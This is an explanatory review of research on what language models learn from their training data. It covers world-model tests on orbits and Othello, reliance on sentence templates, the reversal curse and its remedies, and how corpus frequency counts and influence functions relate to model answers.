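The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text prediction. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two properties. Chinchilla could then solve cases in which the answer was the third property, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. This shows that text prediction can produce a usable method of experiment, although the researchers had selected examples that worked well, and the model had only a few options at each step.

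These findings are compatible with the box game because the demonstrators differ. The expert in the box game knew something that the records left out. Lampinen's demonstrator started with no more knowledge than the learner, and the records showed how it found the answer, so they contained everything that its later choices depended on. Web text includes both kinds of record. A repair manual usually gives the conclusion of somebody who already knew the answer, while a long forum thread about the same fault may include the failed attempts and what each one ruled out. A thread like that gives a model much better material for learning how to find things out.

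Learning such a method is also different from knowing the answer. In a further test, Lampinen and colleagues found that the agent had to intervene in the new situation because watching it was not enough. They expect active training to produce more robust strategies than passive training, and they note that real causal structures can be far more complex than their five-variable examples. A model that has read about thousands of experiments may know how to test a suspected cause, but that knowledge is of little use for a new question if the model has to answer without running any tests.

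## Experiments that train models on data with known rules

When researchers write the rules that generate a model's training data, they can test the model on cases where the true rules and a simpler substitute give different answers. The agent that learned to experiment on five variables and the larger OLMo models that learned a hidden ordering passed such tests, but many other models have failed them.

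Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, designed a test for models trained on data generated by a finite automaton. A finite automaton is a system with a limited number of states, in which each input symbol leads from one state to another. For example, each turn on a drive through a city takes the driver from one junction to the next. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two routes lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. A model that has learned the street map should therefore allow the same next turns after any two routes that end at the same junction. The researchers applied this test to navigation, games and logic puzzles. Their models did well on the usual tests, but the new measures showed that the models' maps were much less coherent than those tests suggested, and the models could fail at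 tasks only slightly different from their training task.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, applied a related test to planetary motion. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. This law also applies to many problems besides orbits. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned Newton's law.

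They simulated 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system with one star and up to ten planets. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, to predict the next token. It had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. In solar systems that the model had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

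Since a model could achieve this with or without Newton's law, the researchers looked at how it learned something new. Their method, the inductive bias probe, fine-tunes the model on a few examples of a new task whose answer depends only on the true state of the system, then checks how the model extends those examples to other inputs.

The method is easiest to follow in their simplest setting, a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1 and can step left, step right or stay. The sequence "right, right, left" ends at position 2, and so does "stay, right". The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences and record its answers for other sequences. After doing this for 100 random labellings, they calculate two scores:

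R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ end in the same state )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ end in different states )

Here m(x) is the fine-tuned model's answer for sequence x. R-IB is high if the model gives similar answers to sequences in the same state, and D-IB is high if it gives different answers to sequences in different states. Neither score is enough alone. For example, a model that gives the same answer to every sequence gets a perfect R-IB. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

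For orbits, the state consists of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses of the bodies, and the new task is to predict a simple function of these. The fine-tuned model often gave similar answers for very different states, and its answers often differed even when two states were similar.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the force itself. Given 1% of the true force values for our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, an automated search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different laws, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied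 to the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses and positions and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, which had to infer the masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so the positions do not reveal it. The researchers reduced this problem by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals more about both masses. Its answers implied the law F ∝ m₁/eʳ, in which force correctly weakens with distance, but the law is still wrong.

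Models trained on the board game Othello seem to learn instead mainly the information about the board that they need to predict the next move. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but its scores on the probe were only 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write out the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same moves as the correct one. The models also tended to confuse two different boards more when both allowed the same moves. Researchers can decode board positions from inside Othello models, but *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) notes that such decoding may wrongly suggest a sound world model.

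However, learning to predict Othello moves did help a transformer decide which player had more pieces on the board. The model trained on moves first reached 95.6% accuracy on this task, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. It had therefore learned a good deal about the board from predicting moves, although the probe showed that this knowledge was incomplete.

### How the choice of input changes what the model learns

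Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the released orbit model to find the cause of its failure. They started with the 7,000 bins. Each bin begins training with a random list of numbers, its embedding, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. A linear function fitted to read each bin's true position from its trained embedding was only moderately accurate, with an R² of about 0.86 (1 would be perfect). A circular orbit plotted from these readings broke up into four fuzzy clouds. The force depends on the distance to the star, which is hard to work out from such imprecise positions.

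In a simpler experiment with waves in one dimension, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins means that about 2.2 times as much data is needed to get an equally good map. The formula was fitted with at most 1,024 bins, and in larger runs the gains from more data slowed down. Using fewer, wider bins helped most, although very wide bins make the predictions too coarse.

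The alternative is to give the network plain coordinates, with no bins. The original researchers had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that a model predicting many steps ahead has to build on its own earlier predictions, so small errors grow until the planet falls into the star or flies away. Bins limit this problem because the model can only choose from a fixed set of positions. Liu's team instead added small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to correct for them. With a suitable amount of this noise, plain coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

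But the model still did not represent the force precisely. When its input included the last 100 positions, a linear function could recover the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When the researchers limited the input to the last two positions, a linear function could recover the force better (about 0.999) than the dimensions of the ellipse (about 0.9). The first model fitted a curve to past positions and continued it, as Kepler did, while the second used the force to calculate the next position, as Newton did.

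A standard approximation for motion over a short interval Δt shows why two positions favour the force:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

In this formula, r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line from the last two positions, and the third bends the path towards the star. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so a network given only two positions can hardly predict the next one without computing something equivalent to the force.

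Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by giving every star in their orbit data the same mass. In the original data, the stars' masses vary, so a model would need at least three positions, not just two, to work out how strongly a star pulls. Liu and colleagues also tested their network by reading quantities out of it, whereas the original researchers fine-tuned theirs on a new task. So they showed that a transformer can represent Newton's force, but not that it would use it on an unfamiliar problem.

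Their work still shows that transformers trained on prediction can in some cases learn the law behind their data, contrary to the broadest reading of the original result. The original failure depended partly on how the experimenters wrote down numbers and how much of the past they gave the model. Both factors are relevant to language models, which also read numbers as tokens and have very long contexts.

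However, their work strengthens a narrower version of the original claim, that accurate prediction does not show that a model has learned the underlying law. The models with long contexts predicted orbits better than those with short ones but represented the force less well, so developers who compared only prediction error would choose the long-context, Keplerian models over the Newtonian ones.

The ellipses are hard to call shallow, though, because the simulations left out the planets' pull on one another. Every orbit around a star was therefore an ellipse, and nothing in the data favoured a more general law. Ellipses would give wrong predictions if, for example, a second star passed nearby. Both rules fitted the training data, so the data did not show which one the experimenters intended, as with the stars and moons that Geirhos and colleagues used.

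### Sentence patterns as a cue to the answer

In text, a model can also rely on a sentence's form instead of its content. If questions about geography usually have one grammatical pattern and questions about food another, a model could learn to answer by pattern. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by controlling sentence templates, which it defines as sequences of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb. A model that relies on the template might answer "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar pattern but makes no sense.

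They took pairs such as Paris and France from a database of facts in Wikipedia. The facts covered places, people, organisations and creative works, and each type of fact had its own template. The wording itself was deliberately neutral. Sentences about a place and its country, for instance, stated only that the first "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 such examples. They then asked the models to complete pairs, either with the usual template or with one from another subject area, such as a place in the template for genres. They also replaced words with synonyms or antonyms while keeping the template. The accuracies for the versions of OLMo-2 that had already been through post-training were:

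| Model | Original words, usual template | Original words, other area's template | Antonyms, usual template | Antonyms, other area's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

With the usual template, the models did almost equally well with the original words, synonyms (0.91 to 0.93) and antonyms, even though the antonyms changed the sentence's meaning. With another area's template, accuracy fell by about 0.4 to 0.5 in most cases, and larger models were not consistently better. Base models showed the same pattern. The fall suggests that the models relied on the template, because a model that had simply memorised that France goes with Paris would answer correctly in any template. They did not rely on it alone, since accuracy was only 0.13 to 0.24 when the researchers filled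 the usual template with random words.

The design probably encouraged this result. The neutral wording left few other clues to which fact a sentence was about, so the template was a useful signal. The experiment shows that models readily learn to use such a signal, even after three trillion tokens of earlier training, but not that they would prefer the template if the words also made clear what was wanted.

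Shaib and colleagues also looked for this behaviour in models they had not fine-tuned. They took templates from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions and answers, and classed each one as familiar if the model answered a given item correctly with it, and unfamiliar if not. They then changed the words in both groups. With synonyms, OLMo-2 7B judged the sentiment of tweets with an accuracy of 0.85 in familiar templates and 0.48 in unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 in both.

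This check is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. Sorting templates by whether the model had succeeded with them would produce some gap by itself, because a question the model has just answered correctly is likely to remain easy after a small change. OLMo-2 also scored only 0.46 with antonyms in familiar templates, so unlike the fine-tuned models, it was not ignoring meaning. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these data. The results are consistent with models learning such correlations from real post-training data, but other explanations remain possible.

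### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models can learn a fact in the order it is stated in training without learning it in reverse. For example, a model can learn that the director of a film is Daphne Barrington without learning that Daphne Barrington is the director of that film. They used invented celebrities so that the models could not have seen the facts before. For 30 celebrities, every training sentence put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first. A third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that facts can be stated either way. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings per order.

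After fine-tuning on facts with the description first, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time. Given the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. For facts with the name first, accuracy was 50% in the trained direction and zero in the reverse direction, where the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The result was the same for GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

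If "A is B" appears in the prompt, the models can easily work out that B is A, but they fail to apply this rule to facts stored in their weights.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. This gave 1,573 child-parent pairs, but GPT-4 could name the celebrity from the parent for only 33% of them. For instance, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it includes only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. Post-training may also have made GPT-4 less likely to give information about private people. But base Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

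#### Causes

The simplest explanation of the reversal curse is the training objective. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but the loss for that sentence does not reward predicting A from B, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also notes. The models still fall somewhat short as text predictors, however. Berglund and colleagues point out that people vary the order in which they mention things, so a collection of text that contains "A is B" is more likely than others to contain "B is A". A model that had learned this pattern would make the second sentence more probable after training on the first.

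Models trained with other objectives do better. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in a text, against 0% for Llama. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid words at random and trained models to restore them from the text on both sides. The models then reversed 60% to 100% of the held-out facts in three datasets. When the training never required the models to restore A, accuracy fell to zero in all three. The training data included many other facts in both directions, which taught the models that the relations could be reversed, but they still had to practise predicting A from B for each held-out fact. Restoring hidden words gave them that practice even though they saw the fact in only one order.

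The successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately, rather than as one fact they could use in either direction. The internal activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse, and the researchers found no consistent linear relation between the two. They did not rule out a more complicated link, but this kind of training may let a model answer in both directions without teaching it that the two sentences state the same fact.

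Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, showed that next-token prediction is not the whole explanation for the reversal curse. They trained ordinary transformers from scratch on facts about invented entities. The models saw every fact in both directions for some entities, and in only one direction for others. When each entity was a single token, the models learned to reverse the one-direction facts well. They usually ranked the correct answer first or near the top, with average scores of 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means always first. But when each entity had a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy was zero.

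The researchers suggest two reasons why transformers fail to reverse facts. A transformer recognises a name in the text in its early layers but produces a name as an answer in its late layers, and it may never learn that both stand for the same person. Similar names also activate overlapping parts of the network, so learning about one person interferes with what it has learned about another. A redesigned network that predicts whole entities instead of tokens could reverse facts, but it did worse as more people shared each first name or surname. This supports both explanations, although the redesign works only because the researchers gave the network the position of each entity in the sentence.

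#### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to train models on the missing direction too. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once in normal order and once with the order reversed except within names and other chosen phrases. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks, and it also improved performance on standard tasks when models were compared on the same amount of original text. They argue that more web text alone will not solve the problem, because most facts are rare in a collection of any size and a rare fact may appear in only one order.

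Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to teach models to reverse facts without adding the reversed facts to the training text. If the text stated that Alice's husband is Bob, they added two kinds of question that seem to add no information: "The name of Bob is?", with the answer "Bob", and "The wife of Alice's husband is?", with the answer "Alice". A Llama model with 1 billion parameters could then answer "The wife of Bob is?" for nearly half of 100 invented couples, compared with almost none before.

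This is a smaller step than full reversal, because the second question already links "wife" to Alice, and the model only has to treat "Bob" and "Alice's husband" as the same person. The model still learned a shortcut in the first few training steps. It copied the name after "wife of" and answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. It then largely dropped this shortcut, but slowly returned to it as training went on. The success rate was close to 100% for one-token names and about 10% for three-token names, which fits the finding that single symbols are easier to reverse than names made of several tokens.

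A third approach uses the model's ability to reverse facts in its prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash all the sentences about the invented celebrities in its prompt, and it chose the right name from four options almost every time. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it was almost never right. The researchers then had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the sentences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on the expanded data, the model did about as well as it had with all the sentences in its prompt. This method requires someone to have a model work out the reversal of each fact before training.

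The same researchers found that the reversal curse is weaker when facts belong to a larger body of knowledge. They replaced the words in a real hierarchy of animals and objects with nonsense words, so that "dogs are a type of mammal" became "gruds are a type of abmes". After fine-tuning on 2,200 short articles about this hierarchy, Gemini could reverse some relations more often than chance. Related facts in the articles may have helped. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can use the wings as a clue that eagles are birds, even though they don't prove it. An isolated fact about an invented film director comes with no such clues.

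### From small experiments to models trained on the web

The main strength of these experiments is that researchers can change one thing and see the effect. They can reduce the number of bins, shorten the context or stop a model from predicting A. Outsiders can do none of this with a commercial model trained on trillions of tokens, and they usually do not know which facts its training text contained or in what order.

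A success in a small experiment can refute a claim that something is impossible. Several researchers had argued that the reversal curse was a basic limit of models that predict the next token, but Wang and Sun trained ordinary transformers that reversed facts about single-symbol entities. A failure proves much less, because another setup might succeed. Berglund and colleagues tried several model families, many training settings and a larger dataset of 40,000 examples, but acknowledged that they might have missed a setting that avoids the curse. The orbit model failed for reasons that became clear only when other researchers changed its inputs.

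These experiments don't measure how often the failures occur in practice. In the reversal experiments, the models were trained on each tested fact in only one order, whereas a famous fact appears on the web in many wordings and in both orders. The reversal curse should therefore go unnoticed for most facts that people ask about and appear mainly for rare ones, such as the children of little-known parents. Ordinary writing also rarely ties each subject to a single sentence pattern as strictly as the templates did.

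Fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences may also distort the result. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned Gemini always chose names that had appeared as answers in training, whatever the question. This pushed its accuracy below the 25% expected from random guessing, so part of the measured failure was a bias learned from a narrow dataset. That bias probably does not explain all of the failure. Berglund and colleagues cite a study that estimated how much individual training documents affect a model's output. Documents that mentioned A before B had far more influence on predicting B from A than documents with the opposite order, which suggests that the asymmetry also arises in pretraining.

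The effect of model size is harder to judge, because a failure in a small model may or may not persist in a large one. The reversal results did not improve between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, but only the larger OLMo models learned the hidden ordering when examples were rare.

Web text also gives a model knowledge that the orbit model never had, because it states Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this with three leading models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining force values. Most of the answers were poor. The models did not need to know the masses, because within one system the force is a constant divided by the square of the distance, and the ten values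 were enough to estimate the constant. But the prompt called the values "outcomes" and never mentioned force, so a model first had to recognise that Newton's law applied. The test cannot separate a failure to recognise the law from a failure to calculate with it, and it is weak evidence about the much stronger models available at the end of 2026.

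## Comparisons between a model's answers and its training text

Researchers can search ordinary web text, even though they cannot write down the rules behind it. A few developers have published the full collection of text, or corpus, that they trained their models on. Anyone can count how often a fact, number or phrase appears in it and compare the counts with the model's answers. Most of this work uses the OLMo corpora or the Pile, a public corpus of about 800 gigabytes that is the training data for the Pythia and GPT-J models.

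### Counting phrases

An n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens, so "on the mat" is a 3-gram. An n-gram language model is a general form of the trigram model from earlier. It looks up the last n − 1 words, which are its context, and calculates

P(next word | context) = count(context followed by that word) / count(context)

A longer context usually gives a better prediction, but most long contexts never occur in the corpus, so the n-gram formula divides zero by zero. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with an unbounded n-gram model, which starts with the whole prompt and drops words from the beginning until the remaining words match text in the corpus. This is called backing off.

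Suppose a tiny corpus contains "the lamp is on the desk" five times, "the cat is on the mat" three times and "the dog is on the sofa" twice. The prompt is "My sister's cat is on the". A 3-gram model uses only the last two words, "on the", so it gives "desk" a probability of 0.5, "mat" 0.3 and "sofa" 0.2. The unbounded model uses the longest ending of the prompt that appears in the corpus, which is "cat is on the". That phrase occurs three times, always before "mat", so the model gives "mat" a probability of 1 based only on word counts.

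Liu and colleagues search a real corpus quickly by sorting every position in it by the text that starts there. All the occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other, so a program only has to find the first and the last to count them. Counting a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. With counts from the Pile, the unbounded model predicted 47% of the tokens in new documents written by people, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. It was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names but poor at recalling facts, so matching phrases is much less useful for answering questions than for predicting text.

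To measure how closely a language model follows such counts, researchers use Spearman's rank correlation. They rank a set of m answers twice, once by the probability that the counts give and once by the probability that the language model gives. If d is the difference between an answer's two ranks and there are no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if counts from the training text rank four answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, then the sum of the squared differences in rank, Σd², is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

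Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, call this correlation distributional memorization. Besides using the unbounded model, they counted how often a phrase from a question and a phrase from its answer appear in the same document. For Pythia models answering trivia questions, the correlation reached more than 0.35 and rose with model size. It was not significant for translation, where larger models also produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in the Pile. It was also not significant for school maths problems, but the models solved fewer than 5% of them, so that result is not very informative.

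### Frequent terms and correct answers

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022), one of the first studies of this kind, tested the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on multiplying numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. The model was over 20 percentage points more accurate when the first number was 24 than when it was 23, which is less common in the model's training text, the Pile. With two worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 78 points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the least common tenth. For addition problems, the gap was 17 points. A model that had learned a general method of multiplication should have done about equally well on all the numbers.

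Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found the same pattern for factual questions. They counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000.

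More recent work supports the finding for facts. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that nanochat, a small open model, was more than twice as accurate when more than 50 documents supported the answer as when one to five did. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of the largest Pythia model rose with how often the training text mentioned a person or thing under any name and, less strongly, with how often it used the particular name in the question. This suggests that a model may recall a fact when the question uses a common name but miss it when the question uses a rarer one.

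The arithmetic result is now a less accurate description of what language models can do. GPT-J had to give the product directly, whereas later models usually write out the steps first. By 2024, researchers could choose models that reliably solved simple sums this way and study which training text had helped.

### Learning phases during pretraining

The influence of frequency also changes as a model trains. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied 1,418 model versions saved at different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and included transformers and two other types of network. The researchers measured the probabilities these models gave to words in ordinary sentences absent from the training text.

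Every model's predictions first followed plain word frequency, so common words got high probabilities whatever came before them. The predictions then came to match 2-gram probabilities, then 3-gram, and so on up to 5-grams, the longest the researchers tested. As they did so, they moved away from plain word frequency, especially in larger models.

Michaelov and colleagues also combined a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and how similar its meaning was to that of the preceding words. Together, these measures explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities early in training, when predictions followed frequency most closely. The share later fell but stayed at half or more, even in the largest models.

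Any accurate model will agree with the counts much of the time, because a word like "in" is a good prediction after "she was born" however the model arrives at it. The agreement therefore does not mean that half of a trained model's predictions are shallow. Some of the predictions that the counts don't explain could also be shallow, since they could be based on phrases of more than five words.

Questions are more informative when the more frequently mentioned answer is wrong. For example, France comes up more often than Brazil in the OLMo-2 corpus, but Brazil is larger. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models many questions of this kind throughout training. They fitted a simple statistical model to predict each answer from how often the text had mentioned the two countries so far, their order in the question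 and their true sizes. If the predictions got much worse without one of these, the language model's answers probably depended on it.

They first trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on ordinary text mixed with sentences that stated correct comparisons. When these sentences made up 0.1% of the text, the models at first chose the country that the text mentioned more often, then chose by position in the question, and finally began to choose correctly. With 0.01% or none, they never stopped choosing by position. With 1%, they went straight from choosing by frequency to choosing correctly.

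The researchers also selected ordinary text in which all countries appeared about equally often. The frequency phase became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when the comparison sentences were balanced as well. The correct answers then came earliest. Changing the data gives better evidence of cause than a correlation does, although the selected documents also differed in subject matter.

The same order appeared in OLMo-2 models trained only on natural text. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models kept choosing by position until the end of training. The 13-billion model began to follow the countries' true areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. In the earliest saved version of the largest model, name frequency best predicted the answers for 15 of 18 kinds of comparison. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where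 the more frequent name is usually wrong, so partial knowledge of the answer cannot fully explain the pattern. A model can therefore use a shortcut before it learns the right rule, at least if it is large enough. Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the correct country was also the more frequent one, so the frequency shortcut had not vanished completely.

Two other studies suggest that models keep improving after they have picked up the common phrases. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the rank correlation between Pythia models and the unbounded n-gram model on trivia questions. The correlation peaked during pretraining and then levelled off or fell slightly, while the models kept getting better at answering the questions. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li,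 Fan and Zhou (2025) tested OLMoE, another open model. Its loss on training text related to a set of test questions levelled off before its accuracy on those questions rose, and the delay was longer for maths and code than for general knowledge. Li, Fan and Zhou call text with a low, stable loss memorised. But OLMoE was trained on most of its text only about once, so a low loss can also mean that it had become good at predicting similar text.

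### Documents that state facts and documents that show procedures

Counts show how much relevant text there was, but not which documents affected an answer. Influence functions estimate this without retraining the model. For a document d and an answer a, the score is

influence = g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

g(d) is the gradient of the loss on the document, and g(a) is the gradient of the loss on the answer. The first determines how training on the document would change the weights. The score is high if a change to the weights that makes the document more probable also makes the answer more probable. The matrix H adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in different directions. It is too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

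In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) calculated such scores for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used 40 factual questions and 40 maths questions, and scored 5 million pieces of pretraining text. The maths questions involved two-step arithmetic, linear equations and finding the slope of a line through two points. The models wrote out their steps and correctly answered at least 80% of the questions of each type they were tested on.

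The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For maths questions, the researchers found the answer in the top 500 documents only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Answers missing from the sample do not fully explain this, because the researchers found intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents with much less influence.

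The influential documents for maths often showed a method instead. A formula or code for calculating a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas most factual questions depended on separate sets of documents. Questions that looked like the maths ones but needed no calculation mostly lacked this overlap, so similar wording does not explain it. Some of the overlap did come from the way the steps were laid out.

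Each document usually had less influence on a maths answer than on a factual one, relative to the amount of information in the answer, so in this sense the influence was spread out. But in the larger model, the top few documents accounted for a somewhat bigger share of the total influence for maths than for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it. They scored only 2.5 billion tokens, so more influential documents may lie outside the sample. Their results are good evidence that pretraining can teach a reusable method for simple maths, but they don't show that the models use one for every kind of reasoning.

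The factual side of the contrast is less clear than it looks. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that support particular facts. A model trained on Wikipedia answered correctly on 20.5% of the tested facts that its text supported. The researchers then removed every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact the model had got right, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mentioned only one part unless that part was very common. After retraining, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. The retrained model got 261 of those facts wrong, but got right some that the first model had missed. For instance, with Warsaw gone from the text, the model was less likely to give it as a wrong answer to questions about other capitals. It still got many of the removed facts right, perhaps because it could predict them from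 related facts or from which answers are generally common.

When Sindlinger and colleagues applied influence functions to the facts that did depend on the removed sentences, only 19% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. The method found relevant text, but usually not a statement of the fact. This is a reason to treat individual rankings with caution, although Ruis and colleagues used far larger models. Ruis and colleagues also checked that removing influential documents from a smaller fine-tuning set lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that, in tests on simpler tasks, a plain keyword search sometimes finds the source of a fact better than gradient-based methods and sometimes does worse.

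### Other explanations for the correlations

People explain common facts more often than rare ones, in more ways and alongside more related facts. This would help both a model that learns meaning and one that stores phrases. *NanoKnow* also found that frequent answers were easier for the model even when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so memory cannot fully explain their advantage.

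Kandpal and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that questions about rare facts are simply harder. People given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. This suggests that those questions were not harder to read, but the people did not have to recall anything.

Common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) points out that numbers are also split unevenly into tokens, which affects accuracy. Razeghi and colleagues' comparison does not separate these effects from the effect of frequency.

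The counts are rough overestimates. Of 300 documents that Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Exact searches undercount. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains that they miss a sentence reprinted with different punctuation, and that the public index of the OLMo-2 corpus omits the last stage of pretraining.

The training text of most leading models is secret, so researchers cannot count anything in it directly. They can use public corpora, which resemble one another closely, to estimate how often well-known facts appear in it. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the rankings. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports some success in estimating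 frequencies from a network's internal activity. Neither kind of estimate can show whether a particular document, or a test question with its answer, was in the training text.

### Removing and adding text

Retraining a model on altered text avoids several of these problems. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a set of trivia questions. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but little on questions that had few, which the model could seldom answer anyway. The documents were therefore a cause of the correct answers. The test was fairly imprecise, because it removed about 30% of the corpus and whole documents contain much besides the fact in question.

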